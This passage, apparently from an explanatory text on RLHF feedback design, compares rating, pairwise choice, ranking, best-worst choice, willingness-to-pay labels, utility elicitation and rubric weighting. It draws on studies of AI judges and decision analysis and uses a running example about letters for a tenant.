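
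### Training and testing in the same mode

Bansal and colleagues next trained one reward model on the AI judge's ratings and another on its choices. For each of 553 new instructions, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B. Human annotators then compared the picks with responses from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using either choices or ratings.

When the annotators made choices, unselected Alpaca responses won 33.9% of the time, those picked by the ratings-trained reward model won 39.2%, and those picked by the choice-trained one won 45.1%. When they gave ratings, responses picked by the ratings-trained model improved on unselected ones by 5 points, and those picked by the choice-trained model by 4.3.

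The usual summary is that each mode favours models trained on it. The human evidence that choices favour models trained on choices is thin, because a difference of 0.7 points over 553 instructions could easily be chance. The pattern was clearer with an AI judge. In a repeat with a different type of reward model, the ratings-trained model led by 5.7 points when the judge used ratings and trailed by 3.4 when it used choices. The pattern also persisted when the researchers converted the ratings to pairs and trained both reward models with the same formula, so the training method can't be the only cause.

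When human annotators switched from choices to ratings, the choice-trained model's gain fell from 11.2 points to 4.3. A developer who trains on pairwise labels and evaluates with pairwise votes, as on Arena, would see only the larger figure.

### Distracting features

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared how much irrelevant features affect AI judges when they choose between two answers and when they rate each answer separately. The judges were four open models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge first evaluated pairs of existing answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions on subjects such as mathematics and writing. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or ingratiating, with instructions to keep its content, including any errors.

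The rewrite turned the loser into the winner in about 35% of pairwise choices, but in only 9% of cases when the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7. The rates were almost the same across the three styles and the four judges. The design includes no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the 35% may reflect inconsistent judging or a real improvement in the answer's clarity. Neither obviously explains why the rate was so much lower for scores.

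Tripathi and colleagues' second experiment partly answers the objection that scores might change less simply because they are less sensitive to differences. A judge that gave every response a 5, for example, would never change its scores. The researchers built 400 prompts, each with three formatting instructions that software could check, and told the judges to consider nothing else. When two responses both followed every instruction, the judges gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise choices. When one response broke an instruction, the judges generally identified the better one with either method. After the researchers made the faulty response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that response had broken only one or two of the three instructions, while the accuracy of separate scoring stayed about the same.

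The scores were thus sensitive enough to show a broken instruction, but they may not show a subtle difference in the quality of an argument. The experiment also gave the judge a precise standard to apply, which is the most favorable condition for separate scoring. A judge asked "Which of these replies would help the tenant more?" has no such standard.

### Unstable winners

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested how stable AI judgements are when repeated. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged one pair of responses for each of 29 tasks. They made 50 pairwise choices per task, in random order, and scored each response 50 times on a 10-point scale. On average, 13.6% of choices went against the judge's majority verdict for that task. The rate exceeded 20% on 8 tasks with each judge, and reached 56% on one task. Yet the two responses' average scores differed by only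 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other.

Yagubyan concludes that a forced choice exaggerates negligible differences. That is plausible for the tasks where the winner kept changing, but the scores had little room to show a difference. Yagubyan had deliberately picked strong, closely matched responses, and their averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict in all 50 trials for 8 tasks, and GPT-4.1-mini did so for 10, which would be very unlikely if they were choosing at random. In some of these cases, the judge may have had a slight but steady preference that didn't show in scores bunched near the top of the scale, though it could equally have been a steady bias.

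The scores were noisy too. Yagubyan estimates that 44.7% of their variance came from the judge scoring the same item inconsistently, and that a single score has a margin of error of ±1.2 points. Scoring each response once could not have settled these close pairs either.

Distracting features are a bigger problem for a reward model than unstable winners, because repeating trials won't remove a judge's preference for assertive answers. If a judge chooses A in 26 of 50 trials, the Bradley-Terry lead is ln(26/24), or about 0.08, which correctly represents the responses as nearly equal. Relying on one trial is risky, though. On these tasks, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to match the 50-trial result 95% of the time.

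### What may not apply to human annotators

Neither Tripathi and colleagues nor Yagubyan tested people. An AI judge can score each response in a fresh conversation, with no memory of the others, but a human annotator remembers what she has just read, so her "separate" ratings are partly comparisons. Her standards may also drift as she works. Separate rating could therefore protect human annotators less than AI judges from distracting contrasts.

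Earlier research cited by Tripathi and colleagues found that assertiveness also sways people. In Bansal and colleagues' data, however, the responses that human annotators chose and those they rejected both averaged 49.5 words. This is weak evidence that people resist such distractions, because a length limit kept all the responses short and nobody had rewritten them to be distracting. Nobody has yet measured whether a confident tone sways the same people more when they choose than when they rate. A developer could test this by repeating the MT-Bench experiment with human annotators and adding a neutral rewrite.

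All of these AI judges predate 2026, and newer ones may be more consistent or less susceptible to style. The results are therefore more useful as a list of faults to test for than as estimates of how a current one performs.

### The usual case for pairwise choice

Advocates of pairwise choice often start by arguing that it is easier than rating, which is convincing for tasks without a clear standard. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a poem about roses and a lake in the style of Shakespeare. It is hard to say whether such a poem deserves a 5 or a 6, and easier to say which of two poems is better. But choices are not cheaper overall. Five responses require five ratings, while comparing every pair requires ten choices. For ten responses, the numbers are 10 and 45. A developer can skip some pairs, but each choice still requires reading two responses. Bansal and colleagues paid 150 dollars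 for 24,600 AI ratings and 600 dollars for 46,500 AI choices, with each pair shown in both orders. Covering all the pairs for one instruction therefore cost about four times as much as rating its responses.

A stronger argument for choices is that annotators have different standards. If a lenient annotator rates A and a harsh one rates B, A may win because of who rated it. In Bansal and colleagues' data, a fourth annotator's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points on average. That is about two-thirds of the 1.58-point gap between responses when ratings and choices picked the same winner. A choice avoids the problem because one person compares both responses. Having one person rate all the responses to a prompt would also reduce it, since the same leniency would apply to each.

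Pairwise choice is also supposed to reveal smaller differences. The studies of AI judges support this, but some of the differences it reveals should not count, so the added sensitivity is an advantage only if annotators respond to the differences that matter.

Choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly. Ratings need either another training method or conversion into pairs, which discards every tie, and 57.4% of the AI judge's rating pairs were tied. Choices are therefore more convenient for the developer, but this doesn't show whether they more accurately reflect what people value.

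### Rankings and best-worst choice

Annotators can rank three or more responses at once. Ranking four responses gives the order of six pairs, and the annotator reads each response only once. But the six results are not independent. If she overlooks an error in the response she ranks first, all three comparisons involving that response may be wrong, so a developer who counts the six results as separate labels will overestimate the evidence.

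A ranking can also depend on which responses appear in it. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three responses, then replaced one and checked the order of the other two. The order reversed in 7.1% of cases with the larger model and 10.5% with the smaller one when the replaced response came last in the list, and in 13.5% and 17% when it came first. Ordinary inconsistency probably accounts for some of these reversals, but any systematic effect of the third response would violate the Bradley-Terry model.

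Best-worst choice asks for less than a full ranking. The annotator sees a set of responses and marks only the best and the worst. With four responses, the best beats the other three and the worst loses to the remaining two, so two clicks settle five of the six pairs. In general, a set of k responses gives

pairs settled = 2k − 3, out of k(k − 1)/2.

Picking the best and worst of five responses settles 7 of the 10 pairs, and picking them from eight settles 13 of 28. The unsettled pairs are between responses in the middle of the order, where annotators are most likely to be guessing. This makes the method attractive when responses are short and reading them takes up most of the annotators' time.

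Picking the best and worst responses is still a side-by-side choice, so prominent attributes and distracting contrasts may have the same influence as in a pairwise comparison. The method also assumes that people use the same standard for both picks, but an annotator may look for strengths when picking the best and for faults when picking the worst. A detailed, useful reply to the tenant with one wrong deadline could then be a candidate for both. To check for this, the designer can have one group of annotators mark only the best response and another mark only the worst. If both groups often mark the same response, the best and worst marks should not be combined on one scale.

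### Conditions that favour each mode

| Response mode | Favourable conditions | What to check in a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rating | There is an explicit standard, style should not count, and one annotator or AI judge can score every response to a prompt | Whether most scores fall on one or two points of the scale |
| Pairwise choice | There is no agreed standard, the differences are small, and annotators use rating scales differently | Whether a more confident rewrite of the loser wins more often than a neutral one |
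| Full ranking | There are a few short responses, and the order of the middle ones matters | Whether replacing one response changes the order of the others |
| Best-worst choice | There are four or more short responses, and the developer mainly needs to separate good from bad | Whether annotators pick the best and the worst by the same standard |

For the tenant's message, these conditions favour different modes for different questions. Legal accuracy has an explicit standard, so a housing lawyer could rate each response separately, without seeing a more confident one beside it. Pairwise choice is better suited to judging which response leaves the tenant better able to deal with her problem, because that question has no explicit standard. If the developer has eight short draft letters, best-worst choice in two sets of four would quickly identify the strongest and weakest in each set, but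 comparing letters from different sets would take another round.

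## Measuring how much better one response is

Ordinal feedback records which of two responses is better. Cardinal feedback also records by how much, on a scale where a lead of 4 is worth twice a lead of 2. Ordinal feedback is enough to pick the better of two letters for the tenant. Training an AI system also requires knowing how much better a response is, because the same network answers every prompt, and a change that improves one reply can make another worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The run went well on average, but the model fitted 27% of the examples worse than it had at the start.

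Suppose an update removes a typo from the replies to two prompts and puts a dangerous dosage error into the reply to a third. In each case, about 99% of annotators prefer the reply without the error. Bradley-Terry therefore scores that reply ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, higher than the other. The update gains 9.2 from the typos and loses 4.6 from the dosage, so training favours it with a net gain of 4.6. If fixing each typo really adds 0.2 and the dosage error subtracts 100, the update has a net loss of 99.6.

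A choice rate shows how reliably people pick one response over the other, which depends on how easy the difference is to see as well as how much it matters. When people are divided, the rate may be a fair guide to how strong the preference is, but near 100% it can't distinguish a minor flaw from a serious one. Developers seldom have a rate because most datasets contain only one label per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that standard RLHF then has to estimate strength from what the reward model generalises from other comparisons.

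### A proof that order is not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from labels that show only which response is better on each prompt. In their proof, two models differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to the first prompt, and model 2 gives the better response to the second. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model 1, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model 2. Their labels are identical, so any algorithm must select the same model for both developers, and that model will be the wrong one for one of them.

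The labels in this theorem contain no errors, whereas Bradley-Terry infers strength from errors, by treating a 73% preference as weaker than a 99% one. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Bradley-Terry. Whitfill and Slocum make two other arguments against it. The first, the contrast between a typo and a medical error, is convincing. The second, that the strengths people report don't follow the logistic curve in the formula, is weak, because the curve describes noise in repeated judgements of one pair and doesn't determine how strengths vary between pairs.

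The theorem also covers only comparisons between replies to the same prompt. A designer could ask, "Would you rather correct the typo in this reply or the dosage in that one?" The answer is still a plain choice, but it would distinguish the two developers in the proof. Ordinary labels include no comparisons across prompts. Asking for a number is one way to get such a comparison, provided the number means the same thing on every prompt.

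### Graded labels and ratings

Developers have to turn graded labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better" into numbers before training on them. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three common methods. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the preferred response's lead in score during training, so that strong preferences needed a larger lead. The HelpSteer2 project multiplied the training loss by a weight. Gunter and colleagues treated each label as the probability that the response is better. The reward model INF-ORM also used graded pairs, but on a much steeper scale, which *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) adapts as a loss weight.

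| Project | What the number does | Strongest label | "Better" | "Slightly better" | "Negligibly better" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Margin | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| HelpSteer2 | Loss weight | 3 | 2 | 1 | none |
| INF-ORM | Strength grade | 10 | 3 | 1 | none |
| Gunter and colleagues | Probability | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Nobody measured these numbers. A strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one in HelpSteer2 and ten times as much on INF-ORM's scale, and no annotator said either. Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning the boundaries between labels from the data instead. In their probabilistic version,

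P(label is at or above a boundary) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward lead − boundary)).

Suppose the boundary for "better" is 1.5 and the boundary for "significantly better" is 3. A response with a lead of 2 is labeled "significantly better" 27% of the time and "better" 35% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards and boundaries together. The resulting models predicted labels on new data to within one level about 85% of the time.

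Learned boundaries remove the need to guess numbers, but the same boundaries apply to every prompt. If two replies differ only by a typo, an annotator may call the one without it "much better", meaning that the choice is obvious. The model will then treat the typo as about as serious as the dosage error, as Bradley-Terry did. Instructions can reduce the problem by tying labels to consequences, for example by reserving "much better" for cases where the worse reply could cost the user money or harm their health.

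Developers disagree about whether graded labels are worth the effort. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) warns that merging "slightly better" with "better" discards information. Yet Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin from Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements at larger scale. *ResponseRank* takes a middle course, using only the order of preference strengths within a group of similar judgments, such as those from one annotator. It doesn't assume that two people mean the same thing by "much better", but it still needs each person to use the label consistently.

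Decision analysts have long distrusted differences between numerical ratings, although the numbers look precise. If one response gets 5 and another gets 2, the lead of 3 may not measure how much better the first response is. Wakker and Deneffe (1996) point out in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* that direct ratings may be any increasing transformation of the utilities an analyst wants to measure. Suppose three responses are worth 0, 25 and 100 to an annotator, but she compresses the scale and rates them 0, 5 and 10. Her ratings put the responses in the right order but make the two improvements equal, although the second is worth three times the first.

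### Putting a price on an improvement

People already use money to compare unlike things, so Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators for their willingness to pay. Each annotator put the better response on top and entered the most she would pay to get it instead of the worse one.

Training then minimises the squared error,

(r(better) − r(worse) − stated amount)²,

summed over all the pairs. If she would pay 5 dollars, the reward model learns a lead of 5. The method will find the best model given enough data, according to a second theorem, but only if stated amounts are accurate and a dollar has the same value to a person whatever response she gets. Economists call the latter assumption quasi-linearity, and it is reasonable for sums of a few dollars.

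Five annotators, some undergraduates and some experienced freelancers, provided over 25,000 judgements on pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. They reported that choosing a response and giving a price took 6% to 10% longer than choosing alone. In one version of the task, instead of giving a price, annotators assigned a reference improvement a value of 1 and judged other improvements relative to it. The published dataset of these judgements includes both kinds of answer.

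The values look sensible in extreme cases. One pair with a high value, 6.34, paired a full answer about data structures with a reply that contained only the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A pair with a value of 0.13 contained two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family". In a separate check, however, Whitfill and Slocum found only about 67% congruence between annotators, who received bonuses for congruence and so had some reason to guess what others would say.

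To test whether the amounts added information, the researchers trained one model on them and another with ordinary DPO, then compared each model's reward leads with willingness-to-pay answers on new pairs. The first model's squared error was 55.92% lower. The comparison favours that model because it was trained on the same kind of answer, with the same measure of error. Part of the improvement could also come without learning any differences in strength, because a model that gave every preferred response the same average lead could have a lower error than one whose leads were too large. A fairer baseline would be the DPO model with its leads rescaled to fit the amounts as closely as possible.

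### Whether prices produce better models

The experiment closest to the theorem used two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose and priced the better reply to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training on prices favoured the preferred model in 90.27% of 401 cases, and training on choices did so in 83.29%. The two methods selected different models in 48 cases. In those, the price-trained method was right 91.67% of the time and the choice-trained method 33.33%. (Ties counted as right for both.)

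This is good evidence that strength of preference matters when wins conflict, and that conflicts were uncommon, since the methods agreed in 88% of cases. The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, which makes a lucky result more likely. The same people supplied both the prices and the final verdict, so they may have reached the verdict by adding up their own figures.

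A second experiment replaced the annotators with a reward model that supplied the exact strength of every preference. Training on strengths produced responses with 50% higher average reward, and did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO after more than 14,000. People can't supply exact strengths, so these results are closer to an upper limit on the benefit than a forecast of it.

The third experiment trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on the human data:

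| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Preferred response, weighted by stated price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response, weighted by an AI judge's view of importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Preferred response, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
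| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Attention shifted from style to substance, as a developer would hope. The gains are small, however, and Whitfill and Slocum give no standard errors for them. Both models also scored close to chance on unweighted pairs. A training setting that limits how far the model can move from its starting point had a larger effect than the choice of labels. As that setting varied, the price-trained model's unweighted figure ranged from 34% to 65%. Scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between the two methods. The 5.9% figure alone does not justify adopting willingness to pay.

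### What a stated price measures

These payments were all hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and hypothetical payments are usually similar. But in a review of environmental valuation, the OECD describes a dispute over the method that has run since the 1990s, in which the economist Jerry Hausman called stated-price surveys "hopeless" and accused respondents of inventing answers on the spot. If annotators doubled every price, the error would do no harm, because doubling all rewards leaves every trade-off unchanged. If they exaggerated only the prices of medical corrections, the trade-offs would change.

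Insensitivity to scope is more worrying for a strength scale. In 1986, Kahneman presented survey results in which people in Ontario said they would pay about as much to maintain fishing in one small region as in the whole province. In *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade argue that dollar answers express attitudes more than economic preferences. On their account, someone who hates pollution names a sum that expresses that dislike, however many lakes the question covers. Defenders of these surveys reply that not all of them show this insensitivity, and *Contingent Valuation Surveys* points to over 30 tests with independent samples. In *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, Lopes and Kipperberg (2020) asked Norwegians what they would pay to prevent oil spills of four sizes, and their baseline analysis gave ambiguous results.

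An annotator could do the same with errors. A designer can test for this by asking one random group how much they would pay to correct one wrong deadline in the tenant's letter, and another group how much they would pay to correct five. If both groups offer about 4 dollars, their answers probably reflect how bad it feels to see legal errors, and a reward model trained on them will undervalue correcting the other four.

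Wealth distorts prices in another way. A rich annotator may offer 50 dollars for an improvement that matters no more to her than one for which a student would offer 5 dollars. Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, which removes a difference in scale. Wakker and Deneffe's data offer some support for this kind of correction. Students and finance researchers gave significantly different sums in the same investment questions, but the differences were no longer significant after each person's answers were put on a scale from 0 to 1.

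Those people had all answered the same questions, whereas each pair in Whitfill and Slocum's training data came from one annotator. Suppose one annotator prices three typos at 1, 2 and 3 dollars, and another prices three medical errors at 100, 200 and 300. Dividing each set by its standard deviation (1 and 100) turns both into 1, 2 and 3, so the medical errors no longer count for more than the typos. Assigning pairs at random would make this unlikely in a large dataset, but it would be safer to give every annotator a common set of pairs and scale by their prices for those.

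Minimizing squared error fits the average of the answers, so one extreme answer can have a large effect. If nine people would pay 1 dollar for an improvement and a tenth enters 100, the fitted lead is 10.9. Kahneman and colleagues list high variability among the standard features of dollar answers, so such cases will occur. An irrelevant number shown beforehand can also shift the price people give. As with a choice, the question should specify whose interests count, by asking what the improvement is worth to the tenant.

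### A gamble between responses

The probability-equivalence method from the utility interview can also measure how far apart responses are. For the tenant, the designer picks three replies: a correct letter, an accurate but general summary, and a confident letter that cites the wrong rule. The correct letter gets a utility of 1 and the wrong one 0. The annotator then sees this question:

> Option 1 gives the tenant the summary for certain. Option 2 gives her the correct letter with probability p, and the wrong letter otherwise. At what p are the two options equally good?

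The designer starts with easy cases. At 95% the annotator takes the gamble, and at 20% she takes the summary. The designer narrows the range until she cannot decide, which happens at 70%. The summary's utility is then

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Replacing the wrong letter with the summary is worth 0.7, and replacing the summary with the correct letter is worth another 0.3. She only had to say which option she would take, not put a number on quality.

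The calculation assumes that the annotator treats a 70% chance as 70%, which people usually don't do. On average, they give too much weight to probabilities below about one-third and too little to higher ones, and they especially like certainty. If this annotator treats 70% as 55%, her answer implies a utility of 0.55. The two improvements are then worth 0.55 and 0.45, nearly the same, but the designer has recorded one as worth more than twice the other.

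Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method avoids the problem by keeping the uncertainty the same from question to question, so that its weight cancels. Suppose a tenant will ask about either her deposit or her broken boiler, and the annotator must compare two versions of a chatbot. The first version gives a good boiler reply, R, and a basic deposit letter, x0. The second gives a poorer boiler reply, r. How good must its deposit letter be to make up for that? Call her answer x1. If w is the weight she gives to the deposit question and v the weight she gives to the boiler question, then

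w × (u(x1) − u(x0)) = v × (u(R) − u(r)).

The designer now gives the first version the letter x1 and asks again. Her new answer, x2, satisfies

w × (u(x2) − u(x1)) = v × (u(R) − u(r)).

The right-hand sides are the same, so

u(x2) − u(x1) = u(x1) − u(x0).

The step from x0 to x1 is worth the same as the step from x1 to x2, whatever w and v are. The designer doesn't need to know how likely each question is. But the weights must stay constant, which under some theories requires both boiler replies to be worse than every deposit letter, or both to be better. The set-up suits AI systems because, before anyone types, a model's value depends on which prompt will arrive. Whitfill and Slocum's proofs also treat prompts as uncertain events and a model as a gamble.

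In one of Wakker and Deneffe's experiments, people imagined choosing between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. Wakker and Deneffe used the trade-off answers to find three lifespans with utilities of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. When 20 people valued the same lifespans by stating a probability, as in the question about the summary, their average answers were 0.54, 0.70 and 0.88. Everyone answered the trade-off questions first, so order may have contributed to the difference, but the case for the trade-off method comes from the algebra rather than from this comparison.

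The method has considerable practical drawbacks. Errors accumulate because each answer becomes part of the next question, and by the ninth answer they are about three times as large as in the first. Wakker and Deneffe had to exclude 13 of the 54 people in the lifespan experiment, all familiar with probabilities, and nine of those 13 had given faulty or incomplete answers. Letters also don't vary smoothly the way years and money do, so a designer would need a long series of drafts of gradually rising quality, or a countable outcome such as how many of the tenant's 50 questions the chatbot answers correctly. *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, by Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, later extended the method to measure how people weigh losses against gains. For AI feedback, a realistic use is a small study with patient, well-trained annotators, whose answers can be used to check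 cheaper labels.

### Testing the scale

If preference strengths are real distances between responses, they should add up. If annotators would pay 2 dollars to improve response A to B and 3 dollars to improve B to C, they should pay 5 dollars to go straight from A to C. If they offer only 3.50, no set of rewards can reproduce all three amounts. The closest fit spreads the missing 1.50 equally, giving reward differences of 1.50, 2.50 and 4.00, each 50 cents off.

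Random error could produce such a gap, so the designer needs many answers to each question. If the three averages are independent and each has a standard error of 20 cents, the gap has a standard error of about 35 cents, and 1.50 is far too large to be chance. Different annotators should price each step, since someone who remembers saying 2 and 3 will probably say 5. The same test works for graded labels that a developer has turned into distances. Llama 2's margins imply that two "slightly better" steps should usually add up to "better", so the margins are wrong if annotators usually label the combined step "slightly better".

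AI judges have failed tests of this kind. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six AI models a description of a person's tastes and asked for dollar values of flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Depending on the model, the direct estimate of how much more one offer was worth than another differed significantly from the sum of estimates for smaller steps between them in 6% to 69% of comparisons. Pricing each item separately and subtracting conflicted with the direct estimate more often, in 42% to 88% of comparisons. In 2% to 12.5% of them, the two methods clearly favoured different offers.

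The models included recent ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so a developer who asks an AI judge how much better one response is than another shouldn't assume that its answers fit a single scale. Many of the discrepancies were small, though. For flights and apartments, the best single scale missed the average answers by 2% to 6% of the typical price, but for hotels it missed by 19% to 45%. Ford and colleagues did not test the models on chatbot responses, and they did not test people, whose answers might be no more consistent.

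A scale can be additive without measuring the right thing. Suppose C is 300 words longer than B, and B is 200 words longer than A. An annotator who pays a cent for each extra word will offer 3 dollars for C over B, 2 for B over A and 5 for C over A. These amounts add up perfectly, but they measure only length. The designer therefore also needs to test the scale on choices between improvements to different prompts. Suppose a better deposit letter is worth 5 dollars on the scale, a better boiler reply 3 and a corrected typo 1. A new group of annotators should then prefer a chatbot with the better letter to one with the other two improvements, which total 4 dollars. If most of them choose the other chatbot, the scale is unsafe for training.

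## Setting weights when responses are judged on several criteria

A stated price covers everything an annotator likes about a response, so the developer can't tell how much of it she offered for accuracy and how much for tone. The alternative is to score each criterion separately and combine the scores. Most rubrics do this with a formula that decision analysts call the additive value model:

value = (weight 1 × score on criterion 1) + (weight 2 × score on criterion 2) + …

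The weights usually add up to 1. Suppose annotators score draft letters for the tenant from 0 to 10 on accuracy, weighted 0.7, and tone, weighted 0.3. Letter A scores 10 on accuracy and 4 on tone. Letter B is kinder but contains a small legal slip, and scores 9 on accuracy and 8 on tone.

A = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2

B = 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.7

B wins because the model lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another, at a constant rate. Here a point of accuracy is worth 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3 points of tone. If no amount of kindness should make up for a mistake that would make the tenant lose her case, the developer needs a separate rule, such as a veto.

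A weight such as "accuracy counts for 70%" is an exchange rate between two scales, not a statement about accuracy in general. It has no definite meaning until someone says what the ends of each scale stand for.

### Changing the range

Suppose the developer discards the weakest letters. The rest, including A and B, all score between 8 and 10 on accuracy, but their tone scores still range from 0 to 10. Software then stretches the accuracy scores to fill the scale again, so that 8 becomes 0, 9 becomes 5 and 10 stays at 10.

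Each original point of accuracy now covers five points on the new scale. If the weight stays at 0.7, that point adds 3.5 to a letter's value instead of 0.7, which is five times as much. To preserve the old exchange rate, the developer has to multiply accuracy's weight by the share of its range that is left:

0.7 × 2/10 = 0.14

Tone keeps its 0.3. Dividing both by their sum, 0.44, gives weights of about 0.32 and 0.68.

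| Scale and weights | Accuracy weight | Tone weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.70 | 0.30 | 8.2 | 8.7 |
| Stretched scale, old weights | 0.70 | 0.30 | 8.2 | 5.9 |
| Stretched scale, adjusted weights | 0.32 | 0.68 | 5.9 | 7.0 |

With the old weights, A now scores higher than B, although nobody has changed their mind about either letter. The same thing can happen in training if a developer standardises each criterion separately across the responses to one prompt. Standardising only the weighted total avoids this problem because it does not change the exchange rate between criteria.

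The correction assumes that every point of accuracy is worth the same. If going from 8 to 10 corrects a wrong deadline, that step may be worth far more than a fifth of the full range. In that case, the developer has to ask people for new weights.

### Range insensitivity

People asked for new weights after an attribute's range changes tend not to adjust them enough. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (Fischer, 1995) tested this in two experiments with three ways of asking for weights. For direct importance weights, people say how important each attribute is. For swing weights, they compare the value of moving each attribute from its worst level to its best. For trade-off weights, they balance a loss on one attribute against a gain on another.

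An index of how far people adjust their weights to the range equals 1 if the weights change as much as the model requires and 0 if they don't change at all. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives Fischer's results as 0.12 for direct importance weights, 0.62 for swing weights and 0.63 to 0.78 for trade-off weights. Fischer explained that people take more notice of the range when a method makes them compare differences in value between attributes.

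Earlier experiments had similar results. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), von Nitzsch and Weber tested two methods and found that people adjusted their weights too little to the attribute ranges with both. Their index averaged 0.34, according to Monat. They also found that weights based on whatever range people intuitively had in mind were no better.

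Ignoring the range can be a sensible way to talk about importance, but it produces the wrong weights for a stretched scale. In *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978) had students weight the attributes of apartments and gas-plant sites, and found that the weights barely changed when the range did. They suggested that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to drop it because the list of options has changed.

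Monat illustrates the damage with a car buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 and gives fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. The Accord costs $16,100, the Saturn $16,000 and the Cavalier $15,900. The Accord is the best on everything except price. When each attribute is rescaled to run from 0 to 10, the Cavalier scores 7.0 and the Accord 3.0 (Monat prints 0.3, apparently a slip), so a saving of $200 outweighs everything else. Full adjustment would cut the weight on price to 0.179, and the Accord would win by 8.2 to 1.8. For a buyer whose index is 0.62, the level Fischer found for swing weights, Monat calculates a price weight of 0.507, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

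### Swing weighting

For the tenant's letters, a designer using swing weighting starts with an imaginary letter that is as bad as any remaining draft on both criteria. It scores 8 on accuracy and 0 on tone. The designer asks:

> You can make only one improvement to this letter. Would you raise its accuracy from 8 to 10, or its tone from 0 to 10?

An annotator who still holds the old exchange rate values the improvement in accuracy at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and the improvement in tone at 0.3 × 10 = 3.0. She chooses tone, and the designer gives that swing 100 points. He then asks how many points the swing in accuracy deserves by comparison. She should say about 47, since 1.4/3.0 = 0.47. The weights are

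tone = 100/147 = 0.68

accuracy = 47/147 = 0.32.

These match the adjusted weights in the table, and nobody had to correct for the range afterwards. The question works better if the annotator can read a letter that scores 8 and one that scores 10, because she can't tell from the numbers alone what the improvement would do for the tenant.

Decision analysts disagree about what to do when people adjust too little even when asked in this way. Monat reports that Weber and Borcherding (1993), in *Behavioral influences on weight judgments in multiattribute decision making*, concluded that analysts should avoid methods that rely on judgements of importance. Monat would keep those judgements and change the scales. He argues that the ends of a scale should come from the decision maker's experience and aspirations, and should stay the same when the options change. For the letters, that means leaving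 the accuracy scores at 8, 9 and 10.

Fixed scales suit AI feedback because a single rubric may have to cover thousands of prompts, each with a different spread of responses, and nobody will ask for new weights every time. But people setting the weights still need to know what 0 and 10 stand for, or each will imagine a different range.

Monat also doubts that swing weights should be used with fixed scales, because the range would then count twice. The range counts twice only if the weights and the scores refer to different ranges. If the developer applied 0.32 and 0.68 to the original scores, a point of accuracy would be worth only about half a point of tone. An annotator can avoid this problem by comparing swings over the full scale, from 0 to 10 on both criteria.

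### Splitting bias

A criterion also gains total weight when it is split into several parts, an effect called the splitting bias. An annotator might give accuracy 70 points and tone 30. If the form lists politeness, warmth and patience instead of tone, she should divide the same 30 points among them. But she may well give each one 15, because each looks worth something. Tone's share would then rise from 30% to 39% (45 of 115 points).

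Rubrics with equal weights have the same fault, even without human error. If the criteria are accuracy and tone, each counts for half of the score, but splitting tone into politeness, warmth and patience raises its share to three-quarters. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan et al., 2026) gives two examples. In one, a response that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. In the other, a response that gives only a recommendation about longer opening hours beats one that explains both benefits and drawbacks, because three overlapping criteria reward the recommendation.

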